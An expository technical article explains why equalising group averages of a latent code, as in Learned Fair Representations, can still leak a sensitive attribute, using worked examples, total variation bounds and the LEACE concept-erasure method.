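# Why equalising the group averages of a latent code can still leak a sensitive attribute

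## Latent codes, sensitive attributes and the penalty on group averages

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to remove information about group membership from data before anyone uses the data to make predictions about people. An encoder, a function with adjustable parameters, turns each person's record into a latent code, a vector of numbers that the data holder passes on in place of the record. Each coordinate of that vector is a unit. The sensitive attribute (S) is the group membership that the code should hide, such as gender or age band.

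One way to train such an encoder is to add a mean penalty, a training term that grows with the difference between the groups' average values of each unit. If a unit averages 0.47 for men and 0.31 for women, the penalty pushes the two averages together. The penalty dates back to the field's first method, Learned Fair Representations (LFR), from 2013. Researchers still disagree about how much it achieves, because two groups can have the same averages but differ in other ways.

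### Why pass on a code instead of the records

*Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that wants its engineering, sales and marketing teams to build predictive models from its users' personal information, preferences and sales figures. The leadership must ensure that none of the resulting decisions discriminates against a demographic group. If every team trains on raw records, the leadership must audit every model, which can become prohibitively expensive. Alternatively, one designated team can turn the records into codes with S removed. The leadership can then audit the codes and let the other teams build whatever models they like.

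Deleting the column that holds S does not achieve this, because other features in the record often predict S. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017) discuss this problem of "redundant encodings" in *Provably Fair Representations*, using the example of redlining, in which a lender treats an applicant's neighbourhood as a stand-in for race or class. An encoder therefore has to alter the remaining features as well.

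The division of labour between a trusted data owner and a vendor whom nobody needs to trust comes from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011). Dwork and colleagues had in mind a real case in which an advertising network assigned each website visitor to one of 66 market segments, and the credit card company Capital One used the segment to choose which card to show. They proposed requiring the network to assign people to segments fairly, which would constrain whatever Capital One did with the segments afterwards. Their scheme needed someone to supply a measure of how similar any two people are, and it gave no procedure for people outside the original set.

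Two years later, three of the same researchers and two others removed both obstacles. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) kept the two parties but had a computer learn the mapping from data. An impartial party, perhaps a regulator, builds the codes, and a vendor who sees only the codes builds whatever classifier suits its own ends. *Approaches to Fair Classification* (Pitassi and Zemel, 2019) later described this vendor as "unknown, untrusted, un-auditable". The impartial party cannot count on an un-auditable vendor to choose any particular kind of model, and it cannot count on the vendor's good will either. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes an indifferent vendor, who cares only about accurate predictions, from an adversarial one, who tries to discriminate by S. A recipient is anyone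 who receives the code and builds a model on it, and an attacker is a recipient who tries to infer S from the code.

The same arrangement now appears in medicine, where research centres have begun to share codes computed from medical images instead of the images themselves, because codes take less storage and training further models on them takes less computation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a release of chest X-ray codes for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The sensitive attribute is the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past invasive treatment. The hypothetical attacker is a participating hospital that knows from its own files which of its patients had a tube, and uses those cases to learn to detect a tube from the codes of other hospitals' patients.

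A decision satisfies statistical parity when the same proportion of each group receives it. McNamara and colleagues measure the departure from parity as p(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) − p(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0), where Ŷ is the decision and S is the sensitive attribute. If a bank grants loans to 40% of men and 34% of women, the difference is 6 percentage points. Parity is a coarse standard because, as Zemel and colleagues point out, an employer can meet it by interviewing equal proportions of two groups while deliberately picking unqualified members of one, expecting them to fail.

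A moment is an average of a power or product of units. The mean is the first moment, and variances and covariances are second-order moments. A mean penalty constrains only first moments. Some later methods, such as the one in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015), penalise differences in moments of every order.

A code leaks S if an attacker can predict S better with it than from the group proportions alone. For example, if 60% of a bank's customers are men, an attacker who always guesses "man" is right 60% of the time without using the code.

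### How Learned Fair Representations builds a code

The LFR paper won the 2023 *Test-of-Time Award* from ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, for its influence on the study of fairness. The paper's method is short enough to write out in full.

It starts from a fixed number K of prototypes, v₁ to v_K. A prototype is a point in the same space as the records, so one can think of it as an imaginary person with an age, an income and so on, around whom a cluster of real people gathers. The encoder measures how far a record x lies from each prototype:

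d(x, vₖ) = Σᵢ αᵢ (xᵢ − vₖᵢ)²

Here i runs over the features of the record, and the weight αᵢ sets how much feature i counts. Each group has its own set of weights, because Zemel and colleagues wanted to allow for cases where, for example, high grades in economics predict success at university in one community and excellence in sports predicts it in another. The encoder therefore needs a person's S as an input to compute the code that should hide it.

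A function called the softmax then turns the distances into probabilities:

Mₖ = exp(−d(x, vₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ))

Each person has K probabilities, one per cluster, which add up to one and are larger for clusters with nearer prototypes. This list is the soft assignment M. The sampled cluster Z is a single cluster label drawn at random according to these probabilities.

Training adjusts the prototypes, the feature weights and a set of prediction weights to minimise a weighted sum of three terms.

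- The fairness term is Σₖ | average of Mₖ over people with S = 1 − average of Mₖ over people with S = 0 |. This is the mean penalty, with the K assignment probabilities as the units.
- The reconstruction term measures how well the code preserves the record. It rebuilds each record as x̂ = Σₖ Mₖ vₖ, a blend of the prototypes, and adds up the squared differences between x and x̂.
- The prediction term measures how well the code serves a known task with label Y, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000. The prediction is ŷ = Σₖ Mₖ wₖ, where each weight wₖ lies between 0 and 1, and the term is the usual logarithmic loss for probabilities.

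Pouget and colleagues treat a sum of this kind as the field's general form, though they note that many prominent later methods drop the reconstruction term and keep only what helps with the known task. Zemel and colleagues kept the reconstruction term but gave it a low weight of 0.01. They tried weights between 0.1 and 10 for the other two terms, and also tried zero for the fairness term.

### A case with two prototypes and four people

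Suppose each record is one number, there are two prototypes, and every feature weight is 1. People A and B belong to the group with S = 1, and C and D to the group with S = 0. The prototypes start at 1 and 3, and training later moves the second from 3 to 2. With two prototypes, M₂ = 1 − M₁, so M₁ alone describes each person's code. The last column gives the prediction ŷ after the move, with prediction weights w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.9.

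| Person | S | Record x | M₁ with prototypes at 1 and 3 | M₁ with prototypes at 1 and 2 | ŷ after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.998 | 0.900 | 0.27 |
| B | 1 | 2.6 | 0.083 | 0.100 | 0.83 |
| C | 0 | 1.3 | 0.943 | 0.599 | 0.48 |
| D | 0 | 1.7 | 0.769 | 0.401 | 0.62 |

For example, after the move, A's squared distances to the prototypes are 0.36 and 2.56. The exponentials of −0.36 and −2.56 are 0.698 and 0.077, and dividing 0.698 by their sum gives the entry 0.900.

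With the prototypes at 1 and 3, the average of M₁ is 0.541 for A and B and 0.856 for C and D, a gap of 0.315. The averages of M₂ differ by the same amount in the other direction, so the fairness term is 0.63. After the move, both groups average exactly 0.5 on both prototypes, and the fairness term is zero.

Moving the prototypes from 1 and 3 to 1 and 2 raises the reconstruction term from 0.51 to 1.00, mostly because no blend of 1 and 2 comes close to A's 0.4 or B's 2.6. But with a reconstruction weight of 0.01, that increase adds only 0.005 to the total, while with a fairness weight of 1, the drop in the fairness term subtracts 0.63. Training would therefore favour the move if we ignore the prediction term.

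### From equal averages to equal predictions

The fairness term concerns codes, and what people care about in the end is decisions. Zemel and colleagues connect the two with a short proof. Each person's prediction is the weighted sum Σₖ Mₖ wₖ. Since the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, it follows for either group that

average of ŷ = Σₖ wₖ × (average of Mₖ)

The right-hand side depends on a person's group only through the averages of Mₖ. If those are equal for every prototype, the average predictions are equal too, whatever the weights are. In the table, both groups have an average prediction of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A vendor with a different task would fit different weights but still get equal average predictions, so the impartial party can give an assurance before knowing what the vendor wants to predict.

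When the fairness term is not zero, the gap in average predictions is still at most half that term, as long as the prediction weights lie between 0 and 1. With the prototypes at 1 and 3, this limit is 0.31, and the actual gap for the weights above is 0.22.

This depends on the prediction being linear in the assignments, and Zemel and colleagues state that the property "follows from the linear classification approach". The step from the average of a sum to a sum of averages doesn't work for a model that squares an assignment, multiplies two assignments together or applies a cut-off.

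The second argument is about information. The probability that a random member of a group lands in cluster k is the group's average of Mₖ. Equal averages therefore mean that P(Z = k | S = 1) = P(Z = k | S = 0) for every k, so the sampled cluster Z is statistically independent of S. The mutual information between Z and S is then zero, which means that learning a person's cluster reveals nothing about their group. This is correct as a claim about Z, and it holds whatever model the vendor uses.

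When the group averages are only nearly equal, a rarely used cluster can still reveal a lot about S. Zemel and colleagues therefore need more care when they infer from small differences in P(Z = k | S) that each cluster on its own reveals little about S. Suppose 0.30% of one group and 0.03% of another group of the same size land in some cluster. The difference is only 0.27 percentage points, yet ten out of eleven people in that cluster come from the first group. The mutual information is still small because the cluster holds so few people.

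### What Zemel and colleagues measured

"Learning Fair Representations" tests LFR on three datasets that later work has often reused. The Adult dataset covers 45,222 people with 14 attributes each. The task is to predict whether income exceeds $50,000, and the sensitive attribute S is gender. The German dataset covers 1,000 bank account holders with 20 attributes each. The task is to classify them as good or bad credit risks, and S is age. The Health dataset, from a prize competition, covers 147,473 patients with 1,157 features each. The task is to predict whether a patient will spend any days in hospital in a given year, and S is whether the patient is over 65.

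The comparison methods were ordinary logistic regression, logistic regression with an added fairness term, and a naive Bayes classifier trained on labels altered to favour the disadvantaged group. LFR's average predictions differed very little between the groups on all three datasets, and its accuracy stayed fairly high. Zemel and colleagues found this surprising because their fairness term acts on the code, not directly on the decisions.

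They reported two checks on the code itself. The first was a linear predictor of S, ŝ = Σₖ Mₖ uₖ, with weights uₖ fitted to make it as accurate as possible. On all three datasets, its score was markedly closer to 0.5, their figure for random guessing, than that of a linear predictor using the original records without S. They conceded that this result is specific to the way S is predicted. This is a serious limitation because no linear predictor can beat a constant guess when the group averages are equal, a result He and colleagues state in its general form. A score near 0.5 therefore mostly confirms that the fairness term kept the group averages close on new data.

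The other check measured the largest difference between the groups in average assignment to any one prototype. It was 0.0027 on the Adult test data and similar on the other two datasets. Zemel and colleagues concluded that the mutual information between S and Z is very small and that S "has been essentially forgotten". This small difference supports that conclusion for the sampled cluster.

Their last experiment tested the two-party arrangement. They removed age from the Adult records, trained LFR with gender as S and income as the task, and then, acting as a new vendor, predicted age from the codes. Compared with a linear predictor of age that used the records directly, accuracy fell by less than 7% and the difference between men's and women's average predictions fell by more than 97%. The vendor's model was also linear, and its input for each person was the full set of Mₖ values (the soft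 assignment), not Z.

Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, has included LFR since version 0.13.0, and it also returns the softmax values as codes, not a cluster drawn from them. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, used this version of LFR as a baseline on census income data from Alabama, where their own method gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness. They used logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost in the role of the vendor. Random forests and XGBoost use decision trees, which split people at cut-offs and are not linear in the assignments.

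## How groups with equal averages can still be told apart

In the four-person example, the fairness term fell to zero, but each person's group can still be determined from their code. After the prototypes move, the two people with S = 1 have M₁ values of 0.900 and 0.100, and the two with S = 0 have 0.599 and 0.401. Both pairs average 0.5, but the first two values are 0.4 from 0.5 and the other two are about 0.1 from it. A rule that predicts S = 1 when M₁ is more than 0.25 from 0.5, and S = 0 otherwise, classifies all four people correctly.

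Louizos and colleagues raised this objection to LFR in 2015, noting that its penalty ignores higher-order moments. In their extreme case, every assignment probability is 0 or 1 in one group and somewhere in between in the other. The penalty can still be zero while information about S leaks. Two of the five researchers, Kevin Swersky and Richard Zemel, had also worked on LFR. They made the objection in two sentences of their related work discussion and gave no numbers.

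### Assignments at the extremes and in the middle

Suppose there are two clusters and two groups of equal size. In group A, half the people have M₁ = 1 and half have M₁ = 0, while everyone in group B has M₁ = 0.5. Both groups average 0.5 on M₁, and therefore also on M₂ = 1 − M₁, so the mean penalty is zero.

Linear scores therefore have equal averages too. But the squared distance (M₁ − 0.5)² is 0.25 for everyone in group A and 0 for everyone in group B. Predicting group A when |M₁ − 0.5| exceeds 0.25, and group B otherwise, is always correct. A decision tree can express the same rule with cut-offs at 0.25 and 0.75.

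A softmax never returns exactly 0 or 1, but LFR can come very close because each group has its own feature weights. Suppose half the records in each group are 1 and half are 2, and the prototypes are also at 1 and 2. A feature weight of 10 gives group A's members M₁ values within 0.0001 of 1 or 0, while a weight of 0.1 gives group B's members values of 0.525 or 0.475. Both groups average exactly 0.5, and would do so with any other pair of weights.

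In this case the records reveal nothing about S, since both groups have the same records in the same proportions. The information about S in the code comes from the encoder, which takes S as an input. The fairness term neither encourages nor prevents this. The reconstruction term penalises it, because blurred assignments rebuild group B's records badly. On the Adult data, Zemel and colleagues found that training gave the groups different weights, with the feature "never married" counting for more in women's distances than in men's. This shows that the model could make the two groups' assignments differ in spread, but not that it did.

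### The soft assignment and the sampled cluster

The claim that S "has been essentially forgotten" holds for the sampled cluster Z even in the extreme case. A random member of either group lands in cluster 1 with probability ½, so if we know only that a person landed there, the two groups are still equally likely.

The result is different for the soft assignment M. The two groups are equally likely, so there is one bit of uncertainty about S before we observe M₁. Observing M₁ removes all of it, so M carries one bit of information about S, the most any code could carry.

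The two results are compatible because drawing Z discards information. Z depends on S only through M, so it cannot contain more information about S than M does, and it may contain much less. Finding little information about S in Z therefore doesn't show that M contains little.

Zemel and colleagues move between Z and M without comment. They describe their linear check as predicting S from Z, but the formula uses the values of M. They also call the largest group difference in average assignment an upper bound on the information about S in "the new representations". This bound fails for the soft assignment M, because in the extreme case the largest difference is 0 and everyone's group can still be identified from M. The vendor in their two-party experiment received M.

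### A small difference in spread, repeated over many units

The extreme case is artificial. Real groups overlap, and one may ask how much a modest difference in spread is worth to an attacker.

Suppose a unit follows a normal distribution with mean 0 in both groups, with standard deviation 1 in the narrow group and 1.2 in the wide group. The groups are equal in size. The attacker's best rule is to guess whichever group makes the observed value x more likely. The density of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is proportional to (1/σ) exp(−x²/2σ²), so the ratio of the wide group's density to the narrow group's is

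(1/1.2) × exp[ (x²/2) × (1 − 1/1.44) ]

This ratio exceeds 1 when x² is greater than 2 ln(1.2) / (1 − 1/1.44) = 1.193, which means x is above 1.092 or below −1.092. The attacker guesses "wide" for those values and "narrow" for the rest.

The attacker correctly classifies the 72.5% of people in the narrow group who lie within 1.092 of zero. In the wide group, this limit is 1.092/1.2 = 0.910 standard deviations, and the attacker correctly classifies the 36.3% of people who lie beyond it. The attacker's average accuracy across the two groups is 54.4%, hardly better than tossing a coin.

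But codes usually have many units. If the units are independent within each group, their densities multiply, and the best rule compares the average of the squared values with the same limit of 1.193. The expected average is 1 in the narrow group and 1.44 in the wide group regardless of the number of units, but people's averages cluster more closely around these values as units are added. With fifty units, the standard deviation of the average is 0.20 in the narrow group and 0.29 in the wide group, so the limit is nearly one standard deviation from each group's expected average. The attacker then correctly classifies 83.6% of the narrow group and 80.1% of the wide group, or 82% overall.

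| Independent units | Share of correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 200 | 97% |

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the units are independent, since fifty exact copies of one unit would still give 54%. Real codes fall between independent units and exact copies, so the number of units alone does not determine how much an attacker gains. Still, checking one unit at a time can make a leak look negligible when the whole code is quite revealing.

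### Units that match one by one but not together

One could also match each unit's variance, or its entire distribution, across groups. That would deal with both cases so far, but the groups could still differ in how the units relate to each other.

Suppose a code has two units, each following a standard normal distribution in both groups. Every moment of either unit alone is then the same in both groups. The correlation between the units is +0.8 in group A and −0.8 in group B, so members of group A tend to have two high values or two low ones, while members of group B tend to have one of each. The ratio of group A's density to group B's at (u₁, u₂) is exp(4.44 u₁u₂), which exceeds 1 exactly when the two values have the same sign, so the best rule is to guess group A in that case.

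The attacker is right about 80% of the time. In group A, the second unit can be written as u₂ = 0.8u₁ + 0.6e, where e is another standard normal variable, independent of u₁. On a plane with axes u₁ and e, people scatter evenly in all directions around the origin. The lines u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 0 cross at an angle of 36.9°, and the signs of u₁ and u₂ disagree only in the two wedges between these lines, which cover 73.7° of the 360°. The signs therefore agree for 79.5% of group A and, by symmetry, disagree for 79.5% of group B.

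If an attacker computes a score from these codes by adding separate functions of u₁ and u₂, the average score is the same in each group, however complicated the functions are. To get different averages, the attacker needs a function that combines the two units, such as their product or a decision tree that splits on one unit and then on the other.

A similar problem arises in practice with methods that adjust a dataset one column at a time. A 2015 method by Feldman and others replaces each person's value on a variable with one based on its rank within their group, so that the variable has the same distribution in every group. Johndrow and Lum (2017) objected in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* that this makes each variable independent of the protected attribute but is "insufficient to guarantee" that predictions from several variables together will be independent of it. They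 conceded that the method had worked well in the examples its inventors tried.

Johndrow and Lum's procedure adjusts the variables in sequence, conditioning each on the group and the variables already adjusted. Applied to the two correlated units, it would leave u₁ unchanged and replace u₂ by (u₂ − 0.8u₁)/0.6 in group A and by (u₂ + 0.8u₁)/0.6 in group B. In both groups the new unit is standard normal and independent of u₁, so an attacker can no longer use the sign of the product to infer the group. Johndrow and Lum tried the procedure on criminal records from Broward County, Florida, with race as the protected attribute and re-arrest within two years as the outcome. After the adjustment, both logistic regression and random forests gave nearly identical distributions of predicted risk across races. The random forest result is stronger evidence because forests can detect combinations of variables.

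Pairwise independence, which is weaker than joint independence, is still in use. In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) adjust Swiss administrative data before a decision tree assigns unemployed people to labour market programmes. They describe the resulting assignments as pairwise independent of the sensitive attributes.

Requiring equal covariances would rule out the difference between +0.8 and −0.8, but the groups could still differ in how three units combine. Suppose three units each take the value +1 or −1. In both groups, two fair coin tosses set the first two units. The third unit equals their product in group A and minus their product in group B. Each unit and each pair of units has the same distribution in both groups, so all means, variances and covariances match. However, the product of all three units is +1 for everyone in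 group A and −1 for everyone in group B.

Concept erasure edits existing codes after training so that a chosen attribute can no longer be predicted from them. Current methods differ in which predictors their guarantees cover. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) compares seven earlier methods, and classifies LEACE's guarantee as covering linear predictors and QLEACE's as covering quadratic predictors. A quadratic predictor of S gains nothing from the three-unit code, so a guarantee like QLEACE's would hold for that code even though it identifies everyone's group. KINDER's own method transforms the code with a set of nonlinear functions, and can then compare group averages, covariances and approximations to higher moments.

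### Equal average scores and unequal decisions

Besides letting an attacker learn S, unequal spread can lead to unequal decisions, even when the vendor has no interest in S.

Suppose we swap the groups in the first example, so that everyone in group A has M₁ = 0.5 and group B is split evenly between 1 and 0. A vendor fits the prediction weights w₁ = 0.95 and w₂ = 0.15. Everyone in group A then scores 0.55, while half of group B scores 0.95 and the other half 0.15. Both groups average 0.55, as Zemel and colleagues proved they would. But a lender has to accept or reject each applicant, and if it accepts everyone who scores above 0.5, it accepts all of group A and half of group B.

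If the lender raises the cut-off to 0.6, it accepts nobody from group A but still accepts half of group B, so the 50-point gap now favours group B. For scores between 0 and 1, a group's average score equals its acceptance rate averaged over all possible cut-offs. Equal average scores therefore guarantee only that, across all cut-offs, the gaps favouring one group cancel the gaps favouring the other. Acceptance rates can still differ at the one cut-off the lender is using.

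Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Retiring ΔDP* against using the gap in average scores to measure statistical parity. They trace that measure to Zemel and colleagues, among others. They argue that equal averages are necessary but not sufficient for parity at every cut-off. They propose two other measures, one of which averages the size of the acceptance gap over all cut-offs, so that gaps in opposite directions do not cancel. For the scores above, this measure is 0.40, while the gap in averages is zero.

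They also trained neural networks on several datasets with and without a penalty on the gap in average scores. This is the same kind of penalty, but applied to the scores instead of a latent code. With gender as the sensitive attribute, the gaps in percentage points were as follows:

| Dataset | Gap in average score, without → with penalty | Gap in acceptance rate, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
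| Adult | 25.93 → 1.30 | 21.84 → 15.58 |
| KDD Census | 5.99 → 0.86 | 4.75 → 1.38 |
| ACS-Income | 7.97 → 1.60 | 9.14 → 2.10 |
| ACS-Employment | 6.73 → 0.39 | 5.49 → 1.02 |

On Adult, the penalty removed 95% of the gap in average scores but less than a third of the gap in acceptance. On the other three datasets, it removed most of both gaps. The remaining gap in average scores cannot be used to tell whether a large acceptance gap also remains. After training, Adult had a smaller gap in average scores than ACS-Income but a much larger gap in acceptance.

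Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, give two reasons why such failures happen. The first is that adding a constant to every score changes who clears the cut-off but not the difference between the group averages, so a constraint on the averages doesn't control where the cut-off falls relative to the scores. If the lender's model subtracted 0.1 from every score in the example, the averages would still be equal, but a cut-off of 0.5 would reject all of group A instead of accepting all of it.

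The second reason is that training can produce this loophole without an attacker. A flexible model can satisfy the constraint by greatly changing the scores of a few selected people, which moves the average but changes hardly any decisions. Han and colleagues' toy example has this form: four people in one group score 0.4 and a fifth scores 0.9, while everyone in the other group scores 0.5. Lohaus and colleagues observed the effect in a flexible classifier that they trained on 1,000 people from the Adult data. Tightening the constraint made no difference to the acceptance gap when the model was free to draw complicated boundaries, and began to help only when they forced the model to be simpler.

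### The best that any attacker can do

Each example's rule for guessing S is an instance of the same principle, which also gives the highest accuracy any rule could reach.

Suppose first that the code can take only finitely many values, and write P(m | A) and P(m | B) for the probabilities of the value m in the two groups. The total variation distance between the groups' code distributions is

d = ½ Σₘ | P(m | A) − P(m | B) |

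It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no code value occurs in both groups. With groups of equal size, the attacker does best by guessing, for each m, the group in which m is more likely. The share of correct guesses is then ½ Σₘ max( P(m | A), P(m | B) ). The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the difference between them, and each set of probabilities adds up to 1, so

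best accuracy = ½ + ½ d

For codes that vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, prove the equivalent statement that the lowest attainable error is ½(1 − d). Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, consider a data owner who sells codes to buyers with unknown purposes. They use this result to define a code as α-fair if d is at most α, which holds exactly when no predictor of S does better than ½ + ½α.

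Both results concern balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates in the two groups. It equals ordinary accuracy when the groups are the same size, but the two can differ when they are not. Suppose the wide group makes up 90% of the population in the single-unit example, where the standard deviations are 1 and 1.2. No value of x is more than 1.2 times as likely in the narrow group as in the wide one, which is too small a ratio to overcome odds of nine to one. The most accurate guess is therefore always "wide", with or without the code. The rule with the best balanced accuracy still reaches 54%, and the code still shifts the odds for each person.

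| Example | Gap in group averages | Total variation distance | Best accuracy with equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments of 0 or 1 against 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Standard deviation 20% larger, one unit | 0 | 0.09 | 54% |
| Standard deviation 20% larger, fifty units | 0 | 0.64 | 82% |
| Correlation of +0.8 against −0.8 | 0 | 0.59 | 80% |
| Scores of 0.55 against 0.95 or 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
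| The same scores, accept or reject at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% |

The last row is different because a cut-off turns each score into 1 for accept or 0 for reject, so each group's average becomes its acceptance rate. An attacker who sees only the decisions can guess group A for everyone accepted and group B for everyone rejected, and will be right about all of group A and half of group B.

That rule also explains why the distance d limits a vendor's decisions. Any decision can be used as a guess at S, so the gap in acceptance rates between the groups can never exceed d. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* uses the same idea to bound the unfairness of every classifier by the success of the best adversary. If d is zero, scores and decisions that depend only on the code have the same distribution in both groups, at any cut-off, as *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic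 fairness?* (2026) explains.

Even a small distance allows noticeable disparities. A vendor who accepts everyone whose single unit lies more than 1.092 from zero accepts 27.5% of the narrow group and 36.3% of the wide group. The ratio of those rates is 0.76, which is below 0.8, a threshold for legally acceptable disparity that Del Barrio and colleagues report from the literature. Yet the best attacker identifies the group correctly from this code only 54% of the time.

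The gap between group averages gives a lower bound on the total variation distance d between the groups, but no upper bound. If a unit takes values between 0 and 1, the gap between its group averages is at most d, so a gap of 0.10 means that some attacker can reach at least 55% accuracy. A gap of zero is compatible with any distance from 0 to 1. The sampled cluster Z is an exception, because LFR's fairness term is exactly twice the total variation distance for Z. For M, the term gives only a lower bound.

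Han and colleagues' results on Adult show how far above the floor a real model can lie. Their second proposed measure is the area between the two groups' score densities, which is twice the total variation distance. Penalising the gap in average scores lowered this area from 0.99 to 0.81. By the formula above, the best possible balanced accuracy when guessing a person's gender from the score alone fell from about 75% to about 70%. The remaining gap in average scores was 1.30 percentage points, which on its own implies a floor of less than 51%.

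## The view that equal averages are enough for linear use

Most of the attacks in those examples depend on a nonlinear step, such as squaring a unit or multiplying two units. Many recipients never take such a step. He and colleagues describe recipients who train small neural networks or linear probes on shared codes. A probe is a classifier that predicts some attribute from a code. If every recipient used only linear models, the data holder might need only equal group averages, and matching variances or whole distributions would distort the code for no gain.

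### Equal averages, zero covariance and linear guardedness

The best support for this view is a theorem about linear predictors of S, proved in *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023). A linear predictor has the form ŝ = b + Σₖ wₖuₖ, where the uₖ are the units of the code. A loss function measures how bad a prediction is, and it is convex if the loss of an average of predictions never exceeds the average of their losses. Squared error and the logarithmic loss of logistic regression are both convex. A code linearly guards S if no linear predictor of S has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess under any convex loss.

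According to the theorem, these statements are equivalent:

- The groups have the same average on every unit.
- Every unit has zero covariance with S.
- The code linearly guards S.

The link between averages and covariances is simple algebra. If a proportion p of people have S = 1, then

Cov(uₖ, S) = p(1 − p) × (average of uₖ when S = 1 − average of uₖ when S = 0)

Both groups have members, so p(1 − p) is not zero, and the covariance vanishes exactly when the averages agree.

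To get from equal averages to guardedness, take any linear predictor and suppose that both groups have the same average code, m. Jensen's inequality states that, for a convex loss L, the average loss over a group is at least the loss of the group's average prediction. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction in either group is b + Σₖ wₖmₖ. For each group s, therefore,

average of L(ŝ, s) ≥ L(b + Σₖ wₖmₖ, s)

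The right-hand side is the loss from guessing the same number, b + Σₖ wₖmₖ, for everyone. So the linear predictor does no better than this guess, and therefore no better than the best constant guess.

The converse can be proved using the logarithmic loss alone. Suppose that logistic regression on the code cannot achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess, which assigns everyone the overall probability p that S = 1. Then the slope of the loss with respect to each weight wₖ must be zero at that guess. This slope is the average of uₖ(p − S), which equals −Cov(uₖ, S), so the covariance is zero and uₖ has the same average in both groups.

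A mean penalty of exactly zero is therefore necessary and sufficient to stop every linear predictor from reducing a convex loss. The result also has uses outside fairness. For example, *MidSteer* (2026) builds on it to steer generative models by controlling the covariance between their internal representations and a concept.

### How LEACE edits a code

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is a method for equalising the averages of existing codes. It considers only affine edits, which multiply the code by a fixed matrix and add a constant. Among the affine edits that equalise the group averages, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the code. It has three steps:

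1. Subtract the overall average and whiten the code, which means applying a linear map that makes the units uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1.
2. Find the direction in which the whitened code covaries with S, and remove the code's component along it. A binary attribute has only one such direction.
3. Reverse the whitening and add the overall average back.

As a formula, r(u) = u − W⁻¹PW(u − ū), where ū is the overall average, W is the whitening matrix and P projects onto the direction to be removed. (If some units are redundant, a pseudoinverse replaces W⁻¹.)

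An appendix to *LEACE* gives a small example with two units, in which S is 1 or −1, u₁ is unrelated to S, and u₂ = u₁ + S. In whitened coordinates, the direction to remove is (−0.447, 0.894), and each person's component along it equals their value of S.

| S | Code (u₁, u₂) | Whitened code | After removing the direction | LEACE code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (0.447, 1.342) | (0.894, 0.447) | (1, 1) |
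| −1 | (1, 0) | (1.342, −0.447) | (0.894, 0.447) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1.342, 0.447) | (−0.894, −0.447) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−0.447, −1.342) | (−0.894, −0.447) | (−1, −1) |

Before the edit, u₁ averages 0 in both groups, while u₂ averages 1 in one and −1 in the other. Setting u₂ to zero for everyone would remove this difference, but would change the code by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE instead replaces u₂ with u₁, the best available estimate of u₂ that doesn't involve S, which reduces the average squared distance to 1.

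The edited codes in this example have the same distribution in both groups, so an attacker can learn nothing about S from them. LEACE does not guarantee this in general. In the earlier code where group A's assignments are all 0 or 1 and group B's are all 0.5, the covariance with S is already zero, so LEACE returns the code unchanged, even though an attacker can tell everyone's group from it.

### The case for stopping at the averages

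LEACE computes its edit exactly from a formula. RLACE, the main alternative that Belrose and colleagues tested, searches for a projection by training it against a predictor. They compared the methods on biographies encoded by the language model BERT, with gender as the attribute to hide. LEACE was about 100 times faster than RLACE and was the only method to reduce logistic regression's accuracy on gender to chance with a small edit, though RLACE came close. A classifier predicted people's professions correctly 77.3% of the time from the edited codes, compared with 79.3% from the originals.

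The edits can also be much smaller than those of earlier methods. To remove 18 parts of speech from BERT's codes, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. An older method that repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes the direction it uses had deleted 360 dimensions after 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still beat the majority guess. Even methods that equalise the averages can differ in how much they raise a model's prediction loss. When Belrose and colleagues removed parts of speech from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, which deletes directions without allowing for correlations between units.

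Averages are also few in number. The image codes that He and colleagues studied have 768 units, so each group has 768 averages, compared with 295,296 variances and covariances and about 76 million third-order moments. LEACE uses the covariances of the whole population for whitening, but an error in them only makes the edit larger than necessary, and the averages stay equal. Once the data holder has fitted LEACE on people whose S is known, it can edit other people's codes without knowing their S, whereas LFR needs S.

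Another argument is that if a network encodes S along a few linear directions, removing those directions may be enough to erase it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that linear probes have repeatedly found single directions that predict sentiment, gender, truthfulness and other features, and that moving a model's internal state along such a direction reliably changes its behaviour. But it concludes that the strong claim, that all features are encoded this way, is "almost certainly false" for standard transformer language models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that researchers define the hypothesis inconsistently, and proposes that every claim specify the model, the layer, the feature and the data.

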